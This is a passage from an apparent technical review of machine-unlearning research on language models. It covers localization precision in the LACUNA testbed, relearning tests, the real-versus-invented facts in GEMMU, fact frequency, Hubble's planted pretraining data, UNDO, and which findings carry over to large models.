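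Masking reduced memorization more, as models trained without masks learned more of the records. With masks of 1 or 2 percent, neither model learned enough to be useful, so Boglioni and colleagues chose 5 percent and kept only records that the model could reproduce when prompted. For each of four details (email address, phone number, birth city and driver's license number), the testbed has 100 people to forget and 100 to retain.

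### Localization precision

Localization precision measures how well the weights a method changes match the weights in the forget mask. It is the probability that a randomly chosen weight inside the mask changed more than a randomly chosen weight outside it, with ties counting as half.

Suppose a model has six weights, two of them in the mask. Unlearning changes the two by 0.9 and 0.3, and the other four by 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. There are eight ways to pair a masked weight with an unmasked one. The masked weight changed more in seven of them (the exception is 0.3 against 0.5), so the localization precision is 7/8, or 0.875. A method that changed all six weights equally would score 0.5.

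This probability equals the area under the ROC curve. To draw the curve, the experimenter gradually lowers a threshold and plots the share of masked weights that changed by more than the threshold against the share of unmasked weights that did. In the example, the curve has a height of 0.5 over the first quarter of the horizontal axis and 1 over the rest:

0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.875

Boglioni and colleagues score each weight by the size of its change during unlearning and in two other ways. One measures how far unlearning reversed the change that the weight underwent when the model learned the records. The other compares the weight's change during unlearning with what the same method does to a model trained without masks. They calculate the area for each kind of score and for a combination of them, then report the highest, so that each method is judged by its most favorable result.

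### Results for email addresses

They tested three existing methods and a fourth, OracleGrad. AlphaEdit overwrites facts by changing matrices in chosen layers, in a direction meant to leave other facts alone. MemFlex compares the gradients for the forget and retain sets and updates only the parts of the model where those gradients differ. SimNPO can change any weight. OracleGrad is gradient difference restricted to the weights in the true forget mask.

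The table shows the results for email addresses in the 1B model. The experimenter measures memorization by giving the model the true answer up to each token and counting how often it predicts the next token correctly.

| | AlphaEdit | MemFlex | SimNPO | OracleGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localization precision | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.515 | 0.915 |
| Correct tokens, forget set | 63.2% | 36.8% | 17.7% | 1.6% |
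| Correct tokens, retain set | 58.8% | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Change on MMLU (general exam questions) | +0.1 | −1.5 | −1.8 | −1.2 |
| Change on ARC-Easy | 0 | −6 | −18 | +2 |
| Addresses recovered by relearning | Many | Many | Some | Fewest |

OracleGrad made the model forget the most and left its knowledge of the retain set intact. SimNPO came second but did more damage to general ability. All the changes on ARC-Easy are multiples of two points, which suggests a sample of only 50 questions, so the smaller differences there mean little. On MMLU, the 7B model lost between 25 and 31 points after SimNPO for every kind of record, including 28.8 for email addresses, but never more than 1.5 after OracleGrad.

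MemFlex does some damage that its retain score doesn't measure. After MemFlex, the model still ranked the right token first 98 percent of the time, but its average probability for the correct answers was 1.7 percent, compared with nearly 100 percent after OracleGrad.

For the relearning test, Boglioni and colleagues trained each unlearned model to answer questions about other people whose records it had memorized. They then prompted it 200 times about each of the 100 people in the forget set and counted the people whose address appeared at least once. The models unlearned with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large share of the addresses, and the SimNPO model leaked fewer. But the AlphaEdit model's leaks are not strong evidence of hidden knowledge, because that model already predicted most of the tokens before relearning.

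SimNPO seems to have had a very slight tendency to change weights that store personal records, whether or not it was supposed to remove them. It scored 0.515 on the forget mask, and 0.519 when Boglioni and colleagues counted the retain groups' weights as part of the target too. If SimNPO changed the forget and retain groups' weights equally, a score of 0.519 on the combined target would imply about 0.516 on the forget mask alone, almost exactly the 0.515 they measured. SimNPO was therefore unlikely to be better than chance at telling the records to forget from those to retain.

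### Does precision make removal more robust?

Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust, and some of their best evidence comes from the 7B model. In that model, MemFlex and OracleGrad both reduced correct tokens for email addresses to 1.6 percent and lost 1.5 points on MMLU, but MemFlex was more vulnerable to relearning.

The numerical records show the opposite pattern. For phone numbers and driver's license numbers, SimNPO resisted relearning as well as OracleGrad did, although its localization precision was only about 0.51 to 0.52. In the 7B model, MemFlex leaked no phone numbers, although its precision was 0.500. Boglioni and colleagues report both results and treat the MemFlex result as an isolated exception.

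These records should count as stronger evidence than the email addresses, because a model that had never seen the addresses might guess some of them within 200 attempts. *LACUNA* does not include a retrained model, which would show how often that happens. A retrained model would also show whether OracleGrad's 1.6 percent is too low, since a model that knew nothing about a person could still predict some tokens of an address, such as a common ending. However, the numerical test may have been too easy, because it trained only the last two blocks of the model. A stronger attack might reveal a difference between SimNPO and OracleGrad.

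OracleGrad can change only the masked weights, so its high precision is not itself a finding. It loses points only for masked weights that it leaves unchanged, because these tie with the weights outside the mask. A score of 0.915 therefore means that at most about 83 percent of the masked weights changed.

OracleGrad also differs from SimNPO in its training objective and settings, so its robustness may not come from using the known location of the facts. A fairer comparison would run gradient difference twice, once with the true mask and once with a random mask of the same size.

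In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on TOFU. They trained a model on the retain set, then froze everything except a random 10 percent of the vectors leading out of its neurons and trained those on the forget set. They applied each unlearning method either to that region or to another random region of the same size. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The score summarizes the trade-off between forgetting and retention from 0 to 1, where higher is better. WGA is a weighted form of gradient ascent, and DPO here trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the original answer.

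| Method | True region | Random region | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.61 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.71 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.66 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.37 |

Knowing the true region made no measurable difference, and a second model gave the same result. Lee and colleagues also trained each region to reproduce the internal outputs of the model that had never seen the forget set, and the random region did this about as well as the true one.

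However, the experiments measured forgetting against retention, not resistance to relearning. When unlearning changed only the random region, none of the weights that had learned the forget set changed, so the facts were only hidden, like the birthdays in Deeb and Roger's test with frozen layers. None of the methods hid them very well, since forget quality was still far below the passing level in every case when utility had fallen to 95 percent of its original value. A relearning test on the two sets of models would show whether changing the weights that learned the facts makes those facts harder to recover.

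Removing a record requires changing the weights that store it, but localization precision does not measure whether the record was removed. A method that added 1 to every masked weight and changed nothing else would have perfect localization precision, yet anyone could reverse it by subtracting 1. Replacing every weight with a random number would remove all the records but score only about 0.5.

### An artificial storage pattern

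The mask shows where a record may be stored, but the record may use only some of those weights. Each group's weights hold up to 27 details about 200 people, and an unlearning method has to remove one detail, the email address, for some of them. Suppose only a fifth of the masked weights matter for those email addresses. An ideal method would change only that fifth, but it would score just 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

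The random scattering also puts some methods at a disadvantage. MemFlex selects which parts of the model to update, but every large part of *LACUNA*'s models contains about the same share of masked weights, so no part is a better target than another. AlphaEdit has the same problem because it works on whole matrices. Boglioni and colleagues found that neither method was more precise within the parts it changed. In early tests, they also assigned whole neurons and attention heads to each group, and the models memorized the records about as well as with scattered weights. They chose scattered weights because that design works with any type of model. A version with whole neurons would be a better test of methods that search for larger units.

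Another weakness is that the forget and retain sets always cover different kinds of record. A method might have to forget some people's email addresses while preserving other people's license numbers, so it could succeed without telling people apart, as in the main tests on Random Birthdays. Boglioni and colleagues adopted this design because some methods did badly when both sets contained the same kind of record. During tuning, for example, AlphaEdit could not separate the two sets when the questions had the same form. A privacy request usually names a person, so the harder test, with the same kind of record in both sets, is closer to what a developer would face.

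The 7B model leaked much less than the 1B model, which could mean either that larger models are safer or that the attack was too simple. Models tended to leak the same people's records after SimNPO as after OracleGrad. This might mean that some records are especially hard to remove, but few people's records leaked after either method, so this evidence is limited.

Boglioni and colleagues also acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories in any particular place. For models trained on sensitive data, they suggest confining what the model memorizes to chosen weights from the start.

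## Which findings hold for large models

Most testbeds fine-tune a pretrained model on invented facts, but most of what people want removed from real models was learned during pretraining. *Behemoth* trains its model from scratch partly because a model may store fine-tuned facts differently from facts learned early in training. A method that removes facts about TOFU's invented authors could therefore fail to remove facts about a real person.

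Forget sets are also easier to write for invented facts. *Confess What You Know* (2026) points out that synthetic testbeds deliberately match the forget set to what the model has memorized, because the experimenter has just trained the model on those facts. A developer who receives a request about a real person doesn't know which details the model has memorized, and may train it to forget details it never learned while missing some that it did.

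### How much comes back after relearning

Deeb and Roger compared fine-tuned and pretrained knowledge directly by training an unlearned model on some of the removed facts and testing it on others. They used Random Birthdays for the fine-tuned facts, and the years of major 20th-century events, general exam questions and a filtered version of WMDP for the pretrained facts. They divided the unlearned model's accuracy after relearning by the original model's accuracy after the same training.

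| Facts | Gradient difference | Training on false answers | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained (three datasets) | Over 88% | Over 88% | Over 88% |
| Random birthdays | Under 35% | Under 35% | High |

These percentages include lucky guesses. Guessing alone gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, so if the original model answers nearly all the birthday questions correctly, complete removal would still give about 25 percent. A result under 35 percent is close to that. Correcting for guessing makes less difference for pretrained facts. For example, if the original model scores 60 percent and the unlearned model scores 53, the unlearned model keeps 88 percent of the original score. Subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing leaves it with 28 of 35 points, or 80 percent.

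Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25 percent, yet relearning still brought back the years of historical events. The need to protect other knowledge therefore does not explain why unlearning fails on pretrained facts.

They suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse, like the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found. However, they tested only one fine-tuned dataset, and its facts differ from the pretrained ones in other ways. The model was trained on many differently worded texts about famous events, but on only a few similar sentences about each birthday. It also learned many more facts related to the events. A model that has lost the year of a battle can estimate it from the years of the war, but it has no related facts from which to infer Aidan Li's birth year. Some of the recovery for historical facts could therefore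 be inference.

### Real and invented landmarks

In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison with GEMMU, a benchmark for models that handle both images and text. GEMMU covers 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits, as well as 40 invented people and 40 invented landmarks, such as the Opal Tower in Sydney. The experimenter teaches the invented people and landmarks to the model by fine-tuning, and can then run the same unlearning method with the same settings on real and invented people, or on real and invented landmarks.

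With NPO, accuracy on the invented subjects collapsed during the first pass through the data, while accuracy on the real ones fell much more slowly. This happened in both models tested, LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters and Qwen3-VL with 8 billion. Averaged over eight methods, the difference was in the same direction but smaller, because some methods hardly removed anything and others ruined the model.

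Comparing faces with faces and landmarks with landmarks rules out the type of subject as the cause, but not the type of training. Chew and colleagues used LoRA for both fine-tuning and unlearning, so unlearning could undo the fine-tuning with the same kind of change, as in RESTOR. They acknowledge that full fine-tuning might give different results. The experiment also measured how fast the answers changed, but a model whose answers collapse quickly may still contain the facts.

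GEMMU separates the examples used for unlearning from those used for testing. Each subject has five training images and ten test images, and the test questions use new wording. Scores on the training examples can overstate how well unlearning worked, with accuracy too low on the subjects to forget and too high on those to retain. The gap between training and test scores was much larger for questions with a picture than for text-only questions, probably because photographs of the same subject vary more than sentences about it.

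The two kinds of question also show what a method has removed. After RMU, Qwen3-VL's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about pictures of the forgotten subjects fell from 88.8 to 2.5 percent. When the question named the subject, accuracy fell only from 86.3 to 83.9 percent. RMU stopped the model from connecting the pictures with its knowledge of the subjects, but did not remove that knowledge.

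The 2.5 percent score is also far below the roughly 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. GEMMU has no retrained model for comparison, and it ranks methods by their average score on the retain set minus that on the forget set. A method can therefore rank higher by making a model do worse on the forget set than a model never trained on the subject would.

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) found that tests similarly overstated how well text-only unlearning worked on real subjects such as the Challenger disaster. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model seemed to forget and retain well on a test that measured retention with questions the model had trained on. A wider test showed that some methods had removed little or none of the targeted knowledge, and that unlearning had damaged knowledge the model should have kept.

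### A ranking that changes with the learning rate

Many benchmarks train every method with the same settings. Chew and colleagues showed that this can be misleading when they compared RMU with KL minimization on LLaVA. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, RMU was clearly better and KL minimization seemed to do nothing, but at 5 × 10⁻⁵, KL minimization was much better.

Each method's settings were tuned separately, using only the training examples. The table gives the resulting ranks for all nine methods. SCRUB trains the model to differ from a frozen copy of itself on the forget set and to match it on the retain set. LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on unrelated answers, and MANU switches off selected neurons.

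| Method | Rank on LLaVA-1.5 | Rank on Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 1 | 2 |
| "I don't know" training | 2 | 3 |
| KL minimization | 3 | 7 |
| SCRUB | 4 | 1 |
| RMU | 5 | 4 |
| MANU | 6 | 5 |
| LLMU | 7 | 6 |
| Gradient ascent | 8 | 8 |
| NPO | 9 | 9 |

The two columns agree fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.75, so tuning does make rankings more stable. But KL minimization drops from third to seventh, possibly because the learning rates tried on Qwen3-VL were too low. It changed almost nothing on that model, where the highest rate Chew and colleagues tried for it was 2 × 10⁻⁵, compared with the 5 × 10⁻⁵ they had chosen on LLaVA. On each model, six of the eight methods that use a learning rate did best at one end of the range tested, so a wider search could change the order again.

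Method rankings from invented data did not carry over well. NPO came last on both models, although it is among the better methods in several TOFU studies. MANU had beaten gradient difference on an earlier benchmark of invented people but did not beat it here.

### Does forgetting pretrained knowledge have to cost something?

Chew and colleagues also argue mathematically that pretrained knowledge is harder to remove. They give a model one score for its knowledge of the target and another for its knowledge of other subjects. Forgetting succeeds once the target score falls to a chosen threshold. They measure the harm to other knowledge as the resulting drop in the second score from its value in the pretrained model.

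If the model learned the target by fine-tuning, the developer can go back to the weights from before the fine-tuning. Those weights never held the target, and going back to them takes no compute because they are the starting point for the comparison.

If the model learned the target in pretraining, the developer has to move to new weights. The argument then makes three assumptions about weights near the current ones:

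1. The target score changes by at most K for each unit of distance that the weights move. Lowering it by γ therefore takes a move of at least γ/K.
2. The model is already close to its best on other subjects, so a small move can improve that score at a rate of at most ε₀ per unit of distance.
3. A move of distance d, in any direction, also carries a penalty of at least μd²/2 on the other subjects.

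If ε₀ is less than μγ/(2K), it follows that:

cost ≥ μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K > 0

For example, suppose K = 2, γ = 1, μ = 0.8 and ε₀ = 0.1. The weights have to move at least 0.5. At that distance the penalty is at least 0.1 and the improvement is at most 0.05, so forgetting leaves a net penalty of at least 0.05. A longer move would leave a larger net penalty, because the penalty grows with the square of the distance.

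The result for fine-tuned facts is correct but has little practical use. Going back to the earlier weights removes everything the model learned in the same round of training. In TOFU, that would remove what the model learned about all 200 authors, including the 180 or more it is supposed to remember. The measured drop in performance is zero only because the comparison starts from a model that never knew any of them.

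The result for pretrained facts depends on the third assumption, which Chew and colleagues call strong. It requires every possible change to the weights to harm other knowledge. A large network's weights can often change in some directions with almost no effect on its output. If one of those directions happened to remove the target, the network could forget it without losing other knowledge. The assumption is close to the conclusion itself, because it already includes the claim that the target is entangled with everything else.

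GEMMU's results don't show the predicted damage either, at least for the subjects it tests. After gradient difference on LLaVA, the average of the six forget-set scores fell from 60.6 to 1.7, while the average for the retain set rose from 56.8 to 62.6. The retain-set average probably rose because gradient difference also trains the model on the retain set, and the test covers the same knowledge with new pictures and wording. These scores would not show any damage to the model's other abilities.

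### Damage to general abilities

Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025) did measure such damage in *PULSE*. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 on 100 invented people and then made it unlearn 50 of them. In a separate experiment, they chose 45 celebrities the model had already learned well and made it unlearn 20. The unlearning methods were gradient ascent, gradient ascent with a KL term, and NPO.

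Removing the invented people lowered the model's score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, by at most about 10 percent of its original value, while removing the celebrities lowered it by more than 90 percent. Kawakami and colleagues suggest that pretraining links a person to many other things the model has learned, which makes it hard to remove the person alone.

The two experiments may have differed in more than the source of the knowledge. Kawakami and colleagues report using LoRA for the invented people but do not mention it for the celebrities. The choice of which weights to update can matter a great deal. In one of their tests of gradient ascent, the MMBench score fell from 75.1 to 71.1 when they updated both the language model and the part that connects it to the image encoder, but to 48.8 when they updated only the language model.

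The model can also lose its general abilities when no pretrained knowledge is targeted for removal. Kawakami and colleagues split the 50 invented people into five groups and removed one group after another, and by the end the model had almost none of its general abilities left. Real removal requests arrive one after another, so a testbed with a single request can be too easy even if its facts are realistic.

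One published method seems to work on both kinds of knowledge. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) tested it on concepts that Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B already knew, and on 20 TOFU authors that the models learned through fine-tuning. The method removed the fine-tuned facts effectively and preserved other knowledge better than the alternatives. However, the test measured the accuracy of the models' answers, so it is weak evidence that relearning would not bring the facts back.

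In their survey, Xu and colleagues describe DUAL, a benchmark of Wikidata facts that distinguishes pretrained from fine-tuned facts and takes account of each fact's prominence. Prominence is a likely confound in PULSE, where the model had especially good knowledge of the celebrities.

### How often the model saw a fact

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) tested whether frequent facts are harder to remove. They first trained four models from scratch, with 20 to 210 million parameters, on 10,000 invented biographies in the style of Allen-Zhu and Li. One group of people appeared ten times as often as the others. By the end of training, the models answered about 80 percent of the questions about each test group correctly, so accuracy on the frequent and rare groups was almost equal before unlearning.

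Krishnan and colleagues then used questions and answers to unlearn one attribute at a time. In the smallest model, gradient ascent reduced correct answers about employers to well below 20 percent for both groups. But when the model had to complete a biography instead, its accuracy stayed about 20 points higher for the frequent group, a difference that a test using only questions would have missed.

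The effect appeared at all four sizes and with both SimNPO and gradient ascent. Training the model to answer "I don't know" left biography completion above 98 percent for both groups, so there was hardly any forgetting to compare.

A repeat of the experiment used real facts in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, whose pretraining text is public. A fact's frequency was the number of times its two parts, such as a country and its capital, occurred close together in that text. Facts in the high-frequency group typically appeared at least 100 times as often as those in the low-frequency group. When unlearning reduced the model's usefulness by a similar amount, the rare facts again disappeared more completely. In some cases the model stopped giving the frequent facts but still scored at least 99 percent when judging whether answers about them were true or false.

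This is one of the best examples of a finding that carries over from small models to a larger one, because each experiment makes up for a weakness of the other. Real facts that differ in frequency also differ in other ways. The capital of a large country appears often, for example, but the model has also learned much more about that city. With invented biographies, the experimenters chose which people appeared more often, so the extra repetitions are a much more plausible cause. The two experiments support the direction of the effect but not its size, because the real groups differed in frequency by a factor of 100 or more and the invented ones by a factor of ten.

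Model size had a less consistent effect. In Krishnan and colleagues' larger models, gradient ascent suppressed the answers more completely but left more of the ability to complete the biographies, so these models seemed to retain more of what they no longer gave as answers. On EDU-RELAT, the two larger models did better because they lost fewer other facts. These results are compatible because the first test measured traces of the removed facts and the second measured damage to the rest.

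The effect of frequency also makes the results for celebrities less relevant to privacy, because most people who ask for removal appear in only a few documents. A model may not memorize a phone number that appears twice in its training data. If it does, the number may be easier to remove than an invented fact that an experimenter repeated 100 times.

### Hubble: planting text during pretraining

An experimenter has to control a model's pretraining data to separate a fact's source from its frequency. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did so in *Hubble* at a larger scale than most earlier work. They trained pairs of models on the same English web text and added material to the data of one model in each pair, including book passages, test questions and biographies with invented details such as birthdays and email addresses. The main models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on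 100 or 500 billion tokens.

Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They first removed 7,540 web documents that matched the inserted texts, to keep the counts accurate. The copies made up 0.08 percent of the smaller corpus, and the models did as well on general tests as models trained without them.

For unlearning, this design provides known exposure counts and a measured guess rate, which is the model's score on the biographies with zero copies, since these come from the same source as the others. The paired model without insertions is a useful comparison, but it is not quite equivalent to a retrained model. If an experimenter wants to remove half of the biographies, a retrained model would be trained on the half that was kept, whereas the paired model was trained on none of them.

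Wei and colleagues also varied when the texts appeared in training. In billion-parameter models, text inserted only during the first quarter left no measurable memory by the end. Text inserted only during the last quarter left more memory than the same text spread over the whole run.

Recency and repetition may also confound comparisons between fine-tuned and pretrained facts. Fine-tuned facts are always the last thing the model learned, while pretrained facts that a finished model retains probably appeared repeatedly throughout training. Pretrained facts may be hard to remove because of that repetition rather than because pretraining stores facts in a special way. With models like those in Hubble, an experimenter could keep the number of copies constant, vary only the timing, and see whether late facts are easier to unlearn.

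The amount of other text also affects memorization. With the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized the inserted texts less well when trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. The number of repetitions needed to memorize a fact in a small testbed will therefore be too low for a model with far more training data. Hubble's largest corpus is only a thirtieth the size of Llama 3's, which had 15 trillion tokens.

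Most unlearning experiments use models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but Wang and colleagues tested models with 27 and 31 billion. At these sizes too, a method could ruin one model and leave another usable.

### UNDO on a pretrained model

UNDO damages an unlearned model's weights and then trains the model to imitate the undamaged version. It was the most robust method in small models that had learned Korean or arithmetic. Lee and colleagues also tried it on Gemma 2, a pretrained model with 2 billion parameters, using the biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP.

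Lee and colleagues had trouble with WMDP even before adding UNDO. WMDP comes with texts to forget and texts to retain, but these differ in many ways besides their subject. Lee and colleagues suspect that the unlearning methods trained the model to recognize these other differences, which satisfied the training objective without reducing test scores. They therefore had another language model rewrite all the texts as questions and answers in the same format. In the arithmetic experiment, a program had written both sets, so they already looked alike.

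UNDO slowed relearning in both subjects, whether Lee and colleagues had first unlearned the subject with RMU or with MaxEnt. They tried relearning attacks with different data, text lengths and learning rates, and some attacks slightly shrank the weights first.

But scores on MMLU, a set of general exam questions, were 4.88 percent lower on average. UNDO also no longer had a clear lead, since other methods offered a similar balance between general ability and resistance to relearning.

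Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little training after the damage. They trained the damaged Gemma model on 300 million tokens, 0.015 percent of the number used in pretraining. The small models had needed 20 to 35 percent of their original data to recover when 60 percent of their old weights were replaced. The same share of Gemma's 2 trillion pretraining tokens would be 400 to 700 billion, more than a thousand times what they used. Lee and colleagues therefore had to do less damage, as the table shows.

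| Share of weights replaced (α) | MMLU after retraining |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

With α at 0.6, the model could only guess among the four options, so they used 0.25. This partly supports their explanation, because it shows that the available training could not repair more damage. It doesn't show that more training would restore UNDO's lead, because biology may be harder to separate from useful knowledge than Korean is from English.

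There were some signs of this problem in the small models, where an α of 0.25 was high enough for noticeable gains in language but too low for clear gains in arithmetic. But the small models were a poor guide to how much data a repair needs, because a model trained on little data takes much less to repair.

### What carries over

The table lists the main kinds of conclusion, ordered by the evidence that they hold for large pretrained models, strongest first.

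| Kind of conclusion | Example | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | A model can match a retrained model's outputs and still relearn a skill quickly | Strong. One counterexample refutes a general rule, whatever the size of the model, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. |
| Failure of a method | RMU leaves facts that relearning can recover | Strong when it recurs. RMU failed on random birthdays and on three sets of pretrained facts. |
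| Direction of an effect | Frequent facts are harder to remove | Fairly strong. It appeared in four small models and in OLMo 7B. |
| Ranking of methods | KL minimization beats RMU | Weak. The order changed with the learning rate, and again between two tuned models. |
| Cost | UNDO needs 60 to 80 percent of the computation of retraining | Weak. Costs depend on the amount of pretraining and on what else the model has to keep. |
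| Numerical threshold | UNDO starts to work well at an α of about 0.55, or a fact needs a certain number of repetitions | Very weak. UNDO's threshold differed between two small models, and the effect of repetition changed with the size of the corpus. |

The table omits successes because they could belong in almost any row. Removing facts from one small model proves that removal is possible in that model, but it is weak evidence that the same method will work on pretrained knowledge, as two of Deeb and Roger's three methods showed.

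### When failing an easy test predicts failing a hard one

Random Birthdays was the easier test for those three methods. All three failed on pretrained facts, but gradient difference and training on false answers passed Random Birthdays, while RMU failed it too. Only failure on Random Birthdays predicted the result on pretrained facts, although three methods are too few to establish a pattern.

A method that fails on an easy task should also fail on a harder one that includes all the same difficulties. For example, a method that removes only one wording of an invented fact will presumably do no better with a real fact that the model has read in a thousand wordings.

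The argument fails when the easy test adds a difficulty that ordinary large models may not have. A failure caused by *Behemoth*'s nearly full model, or by the random scattering of records in *LACUNA*, might not occur in an ordinary large model.

A method can also fail because of poor settings. KL minimization failed on LLaVA at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ but worked at 5 × 10⁻⁵, so an experimenter who tried only the lower rate would have rejected it. Failure at a single setting is therefore weak evidence against a method, much weaker than failure across a wide search.

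Sometimes the two tests have different goals. Gradient difference suppresses answers to TOFU's questions too much to match a retrained model, but that failure is weak evidence about whether the method could remove a dangerous skill.

Researchers may also be wrong to assume that invented facts are easier to remove than real ones. If the experimenter repeated the invented facts many times, they could be harder to remove than a private detail that appeared once or twice in pretraining, even though fine-tuning added them recently and they have few links to other knowledge. A method that failed on the invented facts might then succeed on the private detail.

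A researcher can check for these problems by changing the suspected feature, for instance by training a larger model on the same facts, repeating the facts fewer times or trying a wider range of learning rates. If the failure disappears, the testbed or the settings caused it. If it persists, as the effect of frequency did from 20 million to 7 billion parameters, it is more likely to appear in larger models too.
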